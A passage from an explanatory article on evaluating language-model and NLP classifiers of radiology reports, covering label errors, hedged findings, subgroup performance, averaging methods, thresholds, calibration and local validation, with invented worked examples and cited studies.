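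GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.826 against the experts' labels on the 100 reports, with a PPV of 76% and a sensitivity of 91%. By the experts' standard, then, about a quarter of the findings it listed were wrong. Scoring every model on those 100 reports twice, once against each set of labels, would isolate the effect of the labels.

A model can also outperform the one that labelled its training data. In *Fine-Tuning In-House Large Language Models to Infer Differential Diagnosis from Radiology Reports*, Chen, Verdone and colleagues (2024) trained small models on GPT-4's labels for bone, joint and muscle reports. On 1,067 test reports, the best reached an F1 score of 0.926, compared with 0.908 for GPT-4. This is possible if some of GPT-4's errors were random enough for training to average them out.

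Radiologists had "refined" the test labels, apparently by correcting GPT-4's answers. People who see a plausible label may read the report less closely and accept the label. If that happened here, some of GPT-4's mistakes remained in the test set, and the scores of both GPT-4 and the models trained on its labels could be too high.

### How to check the labels

When a classifier disagrees with a label, developers tend to recheck the label and sometimes find that the classifier was right. Correcting only these labels biases the score upwards. With two possible labels, each correction turns an apparent error into a correct answer, while any errors that happen to match a wrong label are never rechecked and still count as correct.

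Suppose the invented classifier disagrees with the labels on 30 of 600 reports. Experts find that the label was wrong on 12 of the 30, so the developers raise the accuracy from 95% to 97%. But the classifier and the label are both wrong on 12 of the 570 reports where they agree. The true number of correct answers is therefore 570 − 12 + 12 = 570, or 95%. In general, correcting every disagreement gives a score of *a* + *s*, where *a* is the true accuracy and *s*, the bias, is the share of reports on which the classifier and the label make the same mistake.

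A sound check therefore includes reports on which they agree:

1. Write down the labelling rules for the intended use, including what to do with old and suspected fractures.
2. Take all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. Sample agreed positives and agreed negatives separately, and take all the positives if there are few.
3. Shuffle the reports together. Have two readers label them independently, without seeing the original label or the classifier's answer.
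4. Ask a third reader to decide where the two differ, also without showing the original label.
5. Rescore the classifier, weighting the sampled reports to represent all the agreements. Publish the original and corrected scores.

Suppose the readers check 150 of the 570 agreements, chosen at random, and find 3 wrong labels, or 2%. At that rate, the classifier and the label are both wrong on about 11 of the 570. Subtracting those 11 and adding the 12 reports on which the classifier was right and the label wrong gives an estimated accuracy of 95.1%. The estimate is rough because the Wilson interval for 3 out of 150 runs from 0.7% to 5.7%, which puts accuracy on the 600 reports between about 92% and 96%.

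Sensitivity needs particular care because a few wrong labels can change it substantially. If five of the 516 agreed negatives were really fractures, the classifier would have found 54 of 65 fractures instead of 54 of 60, and its sensitivity would fall from 90% to 83%. A small sample of the agreed negatives could easily include none of those five.

Confident learning can help find wrong labels in a large collection. Developers use cross-validation so that the model predicting each report's label has not trained on that report. They then average the predicted probability of "present" across reports labelled present and use the result as a threshold. They flag any report labelled absent whose probability of "present" exceeds that threshold, and do the reverse for reports labelled present. Experts then read the flagged reports and decide whether the labels are wrong.

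This method is good at finding scattered errors but can miss systematic ones. If the labellers always counted healed fractures as positive, the model will do the same with high confidence, and the method won't flag those labels. Checking a random sample of labels against written rules can expose the problem.

Sending only uncertain cases to experts has a similar weakness. In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty and colleagues let a model label reports automatically when it was confident and referred the rest for review. Depending on the settings, the model labeled 55% to 90% of reports, with an average match to the expert labels of 0.86 to 0.92. A hospital using such a system would still need to check a random sample of the confident answers.

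### Hedged reports

A hedged report, such as "Scaphoid fracture cannot be excluded", may not have a single correct label. Two careful readers may label it differently because the labelling rules don't specify how likely a finding must be to count as present. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, points out that researchers usually treat differences between labellers as noise, which assumes that one true label exists.

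How uncertain labels are counted can greatly change prevalence. In the 190,460 chest X-ray reports that Smit and colleagues used, CheXpert labelled pneumonia positive in 4,647 and uncertain in 15,907. Prevalence is therefore 2.4% if only positive labels count and 10.8% if uncertain ones do too. The choice matters much less for fractures, which had 7,364 positive labels and 488 uncertain ones.

The way uncertain report labels are handled can change the measured agreement between report and image labels. Jain and colleagues calculated the best and worst cases by treating every uncertain report label first as a match with the image label and then as a mismatch. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), kappa was 0.46 in the best case and −0.01 in the worst.

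Teams that use language models as labellers have different rules for uncertain findings. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to include both possible and definite diagnoses. Wei and colleagues counted only findings that a report positively documented, but their labelling prompt for GPT-4o did not mention hedging. Some of GPT-4o's apparent errors may therefore come from a different reading of hedged findings. The two human labellers in that study disagreed mainly over uncertain findings and occasional omissions.

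Hedged findings are also harder for models to recognise. Shetty and colleagues trained separate models to pick out different kinds of finding, and the F1 score was 0.75 for uncertain findings and 0.96 for definitely absent ones. Only 52 test sentences contained an uncertain finding, so the 0.75 is a rough estimate.

Developers can score hedged reports separately and show how the overall result depends on the rule for labeling them. Suppose 40 of the 600 test reports are hedged. The classifier flags 25 of them and labels 545 of the other 560 reports correctly.

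| Treatment of the 40 hedged reports | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as "present" | 570 / 600 | 95.0% |
| Count as "absent" | 560 / 600 | 93.3% |
| Leave out | 545 / 560 | 97.3% |

A hospital using the classifier to find patients who need repeat X-rays would want the hedged reports counted as present, and should know that the classifier missed 15 of the 40. An audit of confirmed fractures would count them as absent, which makes the classifier's 25 flags false alarms. Leaving the hedged reports out gives the highest score, but that score doesn't measure performance for either use. A separate "uncertain" label would work for both if the training labels also include it and the hospital decides what staff should do with those reports.

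## Which patients and findings can an overall score hide?

Even when the reference labels are right, an overall score is an average, so the most common kinds of report dominate it. Suppose 60 of the 600 invented test reports, or 10%, are about patients over 80.

| Patients | Reports | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Over 80 | 60 | 83.3% | 8 / 12 | 42 / 48 |
| 80 or younger | 540 | 96.3% | 46 / 48 | 474 / 492 |
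| All | 600 | 95.0% | 54 / 60 | 516 / 540 |

The classifier mislabels one report in six for patients over 80 and one in 27 for everyone else. Patients over 80 account for a tenth of the reports, so overall accuracy is 0.1 × 83.3% + 0.9 × 96.3% = 95%. If the classifier had mislabelled every report on patients over 80, its overall accuracy would still have been 87%.

### Averaging across findings

A classifier with several labels also needs an average over findings. The micro-average pools the counts for all findings, as in the Essen billing-code study, and the macro-average is the plain average of the separate scores. An invented classifier for three findings on wrist X-rays shows how far apart they can be:

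| Finding | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses | F1 score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Soft-tissue swelling | 190 | 10 | 10 | 95.0% |
| Fracture | 54 | 24 | 6 | 78.3% |
| Dislocation | 2 | 3 | 5 | 33.3% |
| Micro-average | 246 | 37 | 21 | 89.5% |
| Macro-average | | | | 68.9% |

The micro-average is high because swelling supplies most of the positives, so anyone who read only that number would not see the classifier's failure on dislocations. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that when each report gets exactly one label, micro-averaged F1 equals accuracy, because every error is a false alarm for one label and a miss for another. In its worked example, the micro-average is 80% although the classifier finds only half the cases in one of the three classes.

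Macro-averaging gives rare findings the same weight as common ones, so the score reflects improvements in classifying them. *Ran Score* (2026) describes a language-model labeller whose macro F1 rose from 0.753 to 0.956 after radiologists helped revise its prompt, with the largest gains on uncommon findings. But a macro-average is noisier than a micro-average. If the wrist classifier had found one more dislocation, its macro F1 would have risen by 4.3 points and its micro F1 by 0.2.

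Researchers also use "macro F1" for two different formulas. One averages the F1 scores, as above. The other averages PPV and sensitivity over the findings first, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Suppose a classifier covers two findings, with a PPV near 100% and a sensitivity near zero for one, and the reverse for the other. The first formula gives a score near zero because both F1 scores are near zero. The second gives about 50% because PPV and sensitivity each average about 50%. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, show that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. A table of scores for each finding, with the number of positives beside each, avoids the confusion.

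### Four labelling tools and older patients

The best-known study of how report labelling varies between patient groups is *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools*, by Santomartino and colleagues (2024). They tested four tools on 3,665 chest X-ray reports from Indiana University and 692 from MIMIC-CXR that they selected to balance age, sex, and race and ethnicity. Three radiologists labelled the reports for 14 findings.

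| Tool | Method | Accuracy, Indiana | Accuracy, MIMIC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CheXpert | Hand-written rules | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| cTAKES | Rules and machine learning | 84.7% | 88.7% |
| RadReportAnnotator | Deep learning | 82.9% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4 | General generative model | 94.3% | 91.6% |

Error rates differed between age groups for every tool, except for RadReportAnnotator on the MIMIC reports. CheXpert, cTAKES and RadReportAnnotator had their highest error rates in patients over 80, averaging 15.8%. GPT-4's error rate was highest in patients aged 60 to 80, at 8.3%. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* wrongly gives the 15.8% average for all four tools. It also reports the researchers' main worry, that image models trained on these labels could inherit the bias.

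The accuracies are micro-averages. With 14 labels for each report, the Indiana set has 51,310 possible answers, and most are probably "absent", which makes high accuracy easier to reach. CheXpert's and cTAKES's scores cover every possible answer, but GPT-4's covers only 76% of those for MIMIC, and RadReportAnnotator's covers less than half in both collections, so the table can't support a close ranking of the tools. The *P* values for age may also be too small, because the 14 answers about one report are not independent.

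The study shows that a good overall score can hide a difference between age groups. It does not show how large that difference would be for a BERT-type model newly fine-tuned on a hospital's own reports, because none of the four tools is a model of that kind.

### Is it age or wording?

Older patients tend to have more abnormalities, which alone could raise a tool's error rate for them. Suppose a tool mislabels 3% of absent findings and 25% of present ones, whatever the patient's age. If a younger patient has one of the 14 findings, the expected error rate is (13 × 3% + 1 × 25%) / 14, or 4.6%. If an older patient has four, it is 9.3%. The error rate roughly doubles, although the tool is equally accurate for both patients on present findings and on absent ones. Older patients' reports may also be longer, with more comparisons and hedging.

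A Scottish study found the opposite age pattern, which suggests that wording matters more than age itself. Casey, Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the performance and reliability of NLP tools*, tested four tools on 1,487 brain CT reports from volunteers in a population study. These are the F1 scores for small vessel disease, which is damage to the brain's smallest blood vessels:

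| Tool | Under 50 | 50 to 70 | 71 and over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EdIE-R (rules) | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| ALARM+ (BERT-type) | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| ESPRESSO (rules) | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Sem-EHR (rules) | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Every tool did worst on the youngest patients. Radiologists often describe small vessel disease and brain shrinkage relative to age, and some tools classified "normal for age" as positive for the condition. Radiologists also hedged more about strokes in reports on younger people. When Casey and colleagues counted ALARM+'s "uncertain" answers as positive, its F1 score for stroke fell by 12 points in the under-50s and 6 in the over-70s. Three of the tools, including ALARM+, had been developed on reports from elderly patients.

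Part of the drop for small vessel disease probably comes from its lower prevalence in younger people, which by itself lowers F1. Few young patients had the disease, so the confidence intervals are also wide. EdIE-R had another advantage, because its developers wrote its rules to match the labelling guidelines used in the test.

Developers can check for such explanations by comparing age groups within each kind of wording. In the invented example, the 60 fractures might divide like this:

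| Fractures found | Over 80 | 80 or younger |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hedged wording | 6 / 9 | 2 / 3 |
| Plain wording | 2 / 3 | 44 / 45 |
| All | 8 / 12 | 46 / 48 |

The classifier finds two thirds of the fractures reported in hedged language in both age groups. Sensitivity is lower in the over-80s mostly because three quarters of their fractures are reported this way, compared with one in 16 for younger patients. The difference still matters because the classifier misses a larger share of older patients' fractures. The remedy is to train on more hedged reports, and adding plainly worded reports on elderly patients would help little.

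Another method is to change only the patient's stated age or sex and see whether the label changes. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* used this design on 705 dental X-rays, adding different races and sexes to otherwise identical prompts. All three models tested, including GPT-5.4, changed some of their recommendations, but the effects were small on average. On radiology reports, the same test would show whether the stated age or sex affects a classifier's label, but it would not detect differences that come from how radiologists write about different patients.

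There is little evidence on newer models. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* tested Llama models on clinical notes rather than radiology reports. The 70-billion-parameter model had a PPV of 0.95 for both men and women, while a 3-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 0.89 for Black patients and 0.83 for Asian patients. One of the two test sets included only one Asian and two Black participants, so it provides almost no evidence about those groups. Some studies lack the data to compare groups. *Out of the Box LLMs Flag Critical Radiology Findings* tested GPT-4 on critical radiology findings but did not record age or sex.

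### Six tools on 95,008 children's reports

Collections of adult reports may leave out children entirely. In *Can Modern NLP Systems Reliably Annotate Chest Radiography Exams?*, Hegde, Ninan and colleagues (2025) ran six tools on 95,008 chest X-ray reports from a children's hospital. Four were commercial products from Amazon, Google, Microsoft (Azure) and John Snow Labs, and the other two were CheXpert and CheXbert. Each tool marked 12 findings, plus a "no findings" category, as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned.

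Labelling so many reports by hand was impractical, so Hegde and colleagues used the tools' majority vote as the reference label, or "uncertain" if there was no majority. Average accuracy against this reference was 62%. John Snow Labs scored highest at 76%, Amazon scored lowest at 50%, and CheXpert and CheXbert both scored 56%. Average accuracy across the tools was 72% for fluid around the lungs, 40% for pneumonia, 32% for fracture and 14% for consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material).

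These percentages measure agreement with the other tools more than they measure accuracy. One report read "No appreciable pneumothorax on the left". Azure correctly answered "negative", John Snow Labs answered "positive", and the other four answered "uncertain". Under the voting rule, "uncertain" becomes the reference label, so the only correct tool is marked wrong. The votes also aren't independent, because CheXbert was trained partly on CheXpert's labels. Those two tools' scores were within 6 points of each other for every finding.

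For some findings, the tools rarely produced a majority. An accuracy of 14% for consolidation means that, on average, fewer than one of the six tools matched the reference label (6 × 0.14 = 0.84). Four or more tools can therefore have matched it together on at most about a fifth of the reports scored. The 14% shows that the tools disagreed about consolidation, but not which of them were right.

The overall scores also hide differences between findings. They are higher than the unweighted averages of the 13 categories, apparently because common categories count for more. Azure scored 69% overall and Google 63%, but Azure's unweighted average is about 55% and Google's is 57%. Azure matched the reference on 98% of "no findings" labels and Google on 70%, which probably explains much of Azure's overall lead.

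Hegde and colleagues found that six tools agreed less when the easy cases were removed. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two labellers, averaged 0.68 over all reports and 0.35 after they excluded reports on which all six tools agreed that the finding was not mentioned.

Keeping only reports on which labellers agree can make a test set easier. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), two automatic labellers agreed on all nine findings in 74.8% of reports, but in only 53.7% of reports that described at least one finding as present or possibly present. A test set built from the agreed reports would exclude nearly half of the reports with a definite or possible finding.

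The evidence of disagreement in the children's study is a good reason for a children's hospital to test a tool against its own radiologists' labels before using it. The study does not show that the tools do worse on children than on adults, because it included no adult reports and scores against radiologists' labels in other studies are not comparable.

### Five stroke reports in London

A test set can also contain too few examples of a rare finding to measure how well a model recognises it. Agarwal and colleagues trained models to sort brain MRI reports into normal and abnormal, and also to recognise seven kinds of abnormality. For the second task, they had 684 labelled reports and set 137 aside at random for testing. The table gives the average balanced accuracy of the eight BERT-type models with extra pretraining on both hospitals' text.

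| Abnormality | Positive test reports | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Atrophy (brain shrinkage) | 45 | 94.0% |
| White matter inflammation | 35 | 90.4% |
| Mass | 27 | 85.5% |
| Small vessel disease | 22 | 91.8% |
| Encephalomalacia (softened brain tissue) | 22 | 93.6% |
| Vascular abnormality | 9 | 74.9% |
| Acute stroke | 5 | 98.7% |

The macro-average of about 90% hides a range of 24 points. Stroke has the highest score but the weakest evidence, since only five test reports (3.6%) described one. The best model for stroke, PubMedBERT, averaged 99.7% over the five versions trained in cross-validation. All five versions must have found all five strokes, because a single miss by one version would have kept the average at or below 98%.

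Finding all five strokes gives a Wilson interval for sensitivity of 57% to 100%. The more cautious exact method gives 48% to 100%, because a classifier that finds 48% of strokes would still find five in a row about once in 40 tries. Five strokes are therefore too few to distinguish an excellent classifier from one that misses a third of strokes. PubMedBERT's published margin of ± 0.2 points doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because it measures only the spread between the five versions.

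The random split made the problem worse. Strokes appeared in 7.6% of the 684 reports, or about 52, so a split that kept the same proportion of strokes in each set would have put about ten in the test set. Even if the classifier had identified all ten, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity would have been 72% to 100%.

### Choosing subgroups before the test

Developers should list the subgroups before they see any results. If they look through dozens of groups afterwards and report the worst, they will often be reporting bad luck. These are reasonable candidates for most report classifiers:

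| Subgroup | Why accuracy might differ |
|---|---|
| Age | More findings in older patients; phrases such as "normal for age" |
| Sex and ethnicity | Different conditions, clinics and referral routes |
| Scan type | Different vocabulary and layout |
| Reporting radiologist | Personal phrases and habits of hedging |
| Report length | More findings; software may cut off the end |
| Negated or hedged wording | The finding's name appears without a plain "present" |
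| Rare findings | Few training examples |

A report's wording can affect the score as much as the type of patient. In *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, radiologists checked a rule-based labeller on 1,000 reports. Its F1 score for fluid around the lungs was 0.93 when the report affirmed the finding, 0.99 when it ruled the finding out and 0.31 when it was uncertain. Shetty and colleagues' combined F1 score of 0.87 similarly hides the gap between their models for definitely absent and uncertain findings.

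If the test set has too few examples of some wording, developers can write their own. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) did this for Jev, a model that checks statements against reports. Jev was right on all 22 plain negations and all 16 uncertain statements but failed on "no evidence to suggest the absence of" an effusion. Stress tests like this can reveal a weakness but don't estimate accuracy on real reports.

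Sensitivity and specificity are better than F1 for comparing subgroups because they don't automatically change with prevalence. In their paper on *meval*, a software toolbox for subgroup analysis, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) also recommend looking at AUROC alongside them. When they tested a chest X-ray image model, its specificity for "no finding" differed between racial groups, but its AUROC did not differ significantly. The model seemed to rank cases about equally well in each group, but the shared threshold produced a different balance of misses and false alarms.

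Testing many subgroups produces false alarms even when the classifier works equally well in all of them. With ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The toolbox uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction to limit this. For ten comparisons, it works as follows:

1. Sort the *P* values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 / 10, the next with 0.05 / 9, and so on.
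3. Stop at the first *P* value above its limit, and count only the earlier ones as significant.

In the invented example, the difference in sensitivity between the over-80s (8 of 12) and everyone else (46 of 48) has a *P* value of about 0.012. The difference would be significant if age were the only planned comparison, but not if this were the smallest of ten *P* values, because the limit would then be 0.005.

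The Wilson interval for sensitivity in the over-80s runs from 39% to 86%, so if the result missed that limit, the sensible conclusion would be that the test was too small, not that the classifier works equally well for them. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) makes the same point about wide intervals and describes a regression that narrows them by up to 20% by sharing information between related groups. This helps with combinations such as women over 80 who had a CT scan, which quickly become too small to score alone. Sutariya and Petersen let users set a minimum group size and limit how many characteristics they combine.

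### Enriched samples and reweighting

A more direct solution is to label more reports from the small groups. Suppose 10% of a hospital's reports are about patients over 80, and its staff can label 600. They could draw 300 at random from the over-80s and 300 from everyone else. If the classifier is right on 250 and 289 of them, its accuracy is 83.3% and 96.3%, as before. The raw total, 539 out of 600, would suggest an overall accuracy of 90%, because the sample contains far too many elderly patients. Weighting each group by its real share corrects this:

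0.1 × 83.3% + 0.9 × 96.3% = 95%

Enrichment lowers the standard error of accuracy for the over-80s from 4.8 to 2.2 points and raises the standard error of overall accuracy only from 0.9 to 1.0. The MIMIC reports in the study by Santomartino and colleagues were a balanced sample of this kind, so unweighted accuracy on them doesn't estimate accuracy on the hospital's usual mix of patients.

Enrichment can also create a misleading gap between validation and test scores. For their X-ray model, Sutariya and Petersen built a test set with about 35 positive images for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups. Average AUROC was 0.84 on the validation set and 0.79 on this test set. They expected a drop because they had designed the test set to be diverse and difficult.

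Rare findings are harder to enrich because nobody knows which reports are positive until someone has labelled them. Developers can use the classifier's answers to sample flagged and unflagged reports separately. Suppose it flags 400 of 10,000 reports as stroke. Staff label 200 of the flagged reports and confirm 140, which implies about 280 strokes among all 400. They also label 600 of the 9,600 unflagged reports and find one missed stroke, which implies about 16 among all 9,600. Estimated sensitivity is then 280 / 296, or 95%. It would have been 100% if staff had found no misses, and 90% if they had found two. The flagged reports give a good estimate of PPV, but the estimate of sensitivity depends on very few misses.

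### One label, several kinds of case

Developers can only plan for subgroups they have thought of. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when one label covers distinct kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately. They call this hidden stratification. Their examples are image models, but a report label such as "fracture present" can combine easy and hard cases in the same way.

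One of the models detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest, with an overall AUROC of 0.87. In 80% of the positive test images, the patient had already been treated with a chest drain. AUROC was 0.94 for these cases and 0.77 for those without a drain. The model was therefore worse at finding untreated patients, who are in the most danger. In another dataset, a model found 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

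Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find the groups that an overall score can hide. Experts can list the important kinds of case in advance and label the cases accordingly, which takes time and misses any kind they don't think of. A program can group similar cases and look for groups with many errors. Or an expert can look for a pattern in the classifier's errors, which is how a radiologist noticed that the patients whose collapsed lungs were missed often had no chest drain.

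Error review is practical for reports because they are quick to read. Suppose the developers of the invented classifier read its 24 false alarms and find that 15 are about old healed fractures. To judge this number, they also need to know how many reports of healed fractures the classifier correctly labeled negative. They search the remaining negative reports and find 25. Specificity is therefore 25 / 40, or 62.5%, for reports of healed fractures and 491 / 500, or 98.2%, for all other negative reports. The overall specificity of 95.6% hid the problem because healed fractures were uncommon. In a clinic that follows up old injuries, the classifier would raise many more false alarms.

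Automatic grouping can find patterns that reviewers miss, but the groups it finds may not correspond to types of patient. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across 15 discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded information such as age, sex and type of view. But the method uses the model's predictions to form the groups. In the worst group, which consisted mostly of images the model had called positive, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 2%. Such a group is bound to contain many false alarms, so its low accuracy doesn't identify a type of patient for whom the model fails. The recorded information didn't clearly describe several other groups.

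Error review and automated searches pick out groups of reports because they contain many errors, so the groups' scores on the same test set tend to be too low. Developers can write a definition of the group, such as "any mention of a healed fracture", and score the classifier on new reports that meet it.

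## What evidence is enough to use a classifier?

Whether a classifier is good enough depends on what the hospital will do with its labels. The invented fracture classifier gets 95% of its 600 test reports right, with 6 misses and 24 false alarms. With those errors, it could be unsuitable for triage but still usable for an audit.

### The same 95% in three jobs

Suppose a clinic produces 100 wrist reports a day, 10 of which describe a fracture, and uses the classifier for triage. The classifier would flag about 13 reports a day, 4 of them wrongly, and miss one fracture. Reading the four extra reports takes a few minutes. The harm from the miss depends on what happens to unflagged reports. If someone reads them all by the evening, the patient waits a few hours. If the clinic stops reading them, nobody may act on the fracture, and a sensitivity of 90% is too low.

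An audit needs the right total, and it matters much less which reports the classifier gets wrong. The raw count is too high, because the classifier flags 13% of reports when only 10% describe a fracture. Auditors who know its error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity, so the corrected share is (13% − 4.4%) / (90% − 4.4%), or 10%. In an audit of 10,000 reports, with error rates measured on the 600 test reports, the 95% interval would be about 8% to 12%. That is narrow enough for planning clinic hours, but not for detecting a rise from 10% to 11%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so auditors would narrow the interval most by labelling more negative reports, whereas a triage team needs more positive ones. The correction also assumes that the error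 rates stay the same, which is risky when an audit compares age groups or years.

If the classifier were used to label scans for training an image model, about 31% of the scans labelled "fracture" would have no fracture in their reports, but only about 1% of those labelled "no fracture" would have one. Unlike a triage service, developers with 100,000 scans can discard every doubtful case. Consistent mistakes, such as labelling healed fractures as new ones, are a greater concern for them because the image model can learn those mistakes.

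### Choosing a threshold

A hospital can put these differences into numbers by deciding how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a report has probability *p* of containing the finding, flagging it has an average cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*ₐ, where *C*ₐ is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it unflagged has an average cost of *p* × *C*ₘ, where *C*ₘ is the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

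*p* > *C*ₐ / (*C*ₐ + *C*ₘ)

Suppose a triage team considers one miss as bad as 19 false alarms. Its threshold should be 1/20, or 0.05. A team labelling scans might consider one false positive as bad as four misses, which gives a threshold of 4/5, or 0.8. On the 600 test reports, the results might be:

| Threshold | Fractures found | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Triage cost | Labelling cost |
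|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 59 | 1 | 60 | 89.8% | 79 | 241 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 6 | 24 | 95.0% | 138 | 102 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 94.5% | 573 | 42 |

The default threshold of 0.5 has the highest accuracy, but it isn't the best choice for either job. For triage, the version with 89.8% accuracy is clearly better than the one with 95%.

This method relies on calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities match how often the finding is present. Among reports that a calibrated model scores at about 0.2, about 20% contain the finding. An overconfident model might score a group of reports at 0.02 when 10% of them describe fractures, and a threshold of 0.05 would miss all of those fractures. Developers can check calibration by sorting labelled reports into probability bands and counting the positives in each band.

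A good AUROC doesn't guarantee calibration. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations between 2001 and 2011. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. But its predicted death rate went from about 1.4 times the real rate at the start (5.6% against 4.1%) to 2.7 times by the end (7.6% against 2.8%). Van Calster and colleagues say calibration is usually more vulnerable than ranking to changes of place and time.

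A change in prevalence is enough to make a classifier miscalibrated. If the wording of positive and negative reports stays the same, the odds that a given report describes the finding should change in proportion to the overall odds of the finding. For example, when the prevalence of fractures falls from 10% to 2%, a report that the classifier scores at 0.5 has about a 16% chance of describing a fracture. Developers can recalibrate by replacing the model's raw output *z* with *a* + *bz* and fitting *a* and *b* to some local labelled reports. They then need separate reports for the final test.

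### A local test, step by step

1. Write down the intended use and the labelling rules. Then freeze everything that affects the answers, including the model version, the prompt, the software that prepares the text and the threshold.
2. Take recent consecutive reports, or a random sample of them, from every clinic that will use the classifier. Keep the awkward ones, such as reports with missing headings. If the hospital also supplied training reports, check for overlap.
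3. Have two readers label the reports without seeing the classifier's answers, and a third settle their differences.
4. Set the pass marks before anyone sees a result, including those for subgroups.
5. Run the classifier silently on live reports alongside normal work, and compare its answers with new blind labels.
6. Switch it on if it passes, and keep testing it.

The number of reports follows from the standard-error formula. To estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 points, the hospital needs

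*n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139 positive reports

About 140 positive reports falls within the usual rule of thumb that Van Calster and colleagues cite, at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller class. At 10% prevalence, a random sample would need about 1,400 reports to include that many, which a clinic with 50 suitable reports a day would collect in four weeks. At 2% prevalence, it would need about 7,000 reports, which would take the same clinic 20 weeks.

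Many tests that look large enough to measure sensitivity are too small to show that it exceeds a required minimum. Suppose the hospital requires the lower end of the Wilson interval for sensitivity to be at least 85%. With 139 positives, the classifier must find at least 127 to pass. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 90% would find 125 on average and would pass only a little more than a third of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the hospital would need about 360 positives.

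Enriched sampling can reduce the number of reports that readers must label. Suppose a hospital has 7,000 reports, roughly 2% of which describe a fracture. Staff first select every report that the classifier flags, that scores above a very low threshold, or that a broad keyword search finds. Readers label all 1,000 selected reports and find 137 fractures. The classifier flagged 126 of these, or 92%.

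The other 6,000 reports still need checking, because the classifier missed any fractures in them. If readers label a random 2,000 of them and find none, the upper 95% limit is about 9 fractures among the 6,000. In that case the sensitivity would be 126 out of 146, or 86%, and the hospital would have labelled 3,000 reports instead of 7,000. If it had labelled only 600 of the 6,000 and found none, there could still be about 30 fractures among the 6,000, and the sensitivity could be as low as 75%.

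Enrichment works only if every report has a known chance of selection and the readers label many of the reports that look negative. Readers shouldn't know which group a report came from, and specificity and PPV must be reweighted, as in any enriched sample.

### Silent running and monitoring

A test on stored reports can miss problems that appear in live use. For example, the live system may send a preliminary version before the final report, or drop a heading that all the stored copies have. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a 2026 framework for hospitals, recommends a silent trial, in which staff check the data, workflow and accuracy before the model's output can affect patients. But a silent trial hides the flags from the staff who would use them, so it can't show whether they would act on the flags or start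 to ignore them after repeated false alarms.

Once the classifier is in use, the hospital can track some figures without labelling any reports, such as the share of reports flagged and the number of unreadable answers, but these are weak checks. At 10% prevalence, the invented classifier would flag about 130 of every 1,000 reports, give or take 21. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, it would flag about 110, which is still just inside the normal range. At 2% prevalence, the same fall in sensitivity would reduce the number flagged from about 62 to 58, a change too small to notice.

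Labelling a random sample is more reliable. With 200 reports a month at 10% prevalence, readers would see about 20 positives, enough to detect a collapse in performance quickly but not a small decline. Collecting 139 positives would take seven months. Staff who check only flagged reports can track PPV, but they won't find positives the classifier missed. The hospital should also repeat the test after any change of template, prompt or model version. If another company hosts the model, the hospital may need a contract that guarantees notice of such changes.

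### A report checker at two Kunming hospitals

An evaluation published in October 2026 met several of these conditions on an unusual scale. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could find mistakes in radiology reports, such as a fracture described on the right but placed on the left in the conclusion. Two senior radiologists labelled all 95,582 eligible reports collected from one hospital over three months, without seeing the models' answers. They found at least one mistake in 4.6% of the reports. The natural error rate is a strength, because earlier studies had often inserted artificial mistakes.

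The team compared five models on 10,000 of the reports, chose Qwen3 and scored it on the whole set. Qwen3 flagged 99% of the reports that contained mistakes, with a specificity of 99% and a PPV of 90%. It would flag about 53 reports a day, five of them wrongly, which one person could probably check.

The 10,000 reports used to choose the model were apparently also part of the final test. The overlap hardly matters, because picking the best of five models on so many reports would raise its score by only about 0.2 points on those reports and far less on the full set. The difference between Qwen3's accuracy on the 10,000 reports (96%) and on the full set (99%) is more puzzling. Qwen3 made 644 errors in total, and an accuracy of 96% would put about 400 of them in those 10,000 reports, a tenth of the full set. Wang and colleagues may have calculated the two figures differently or changed the prompt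 in between.

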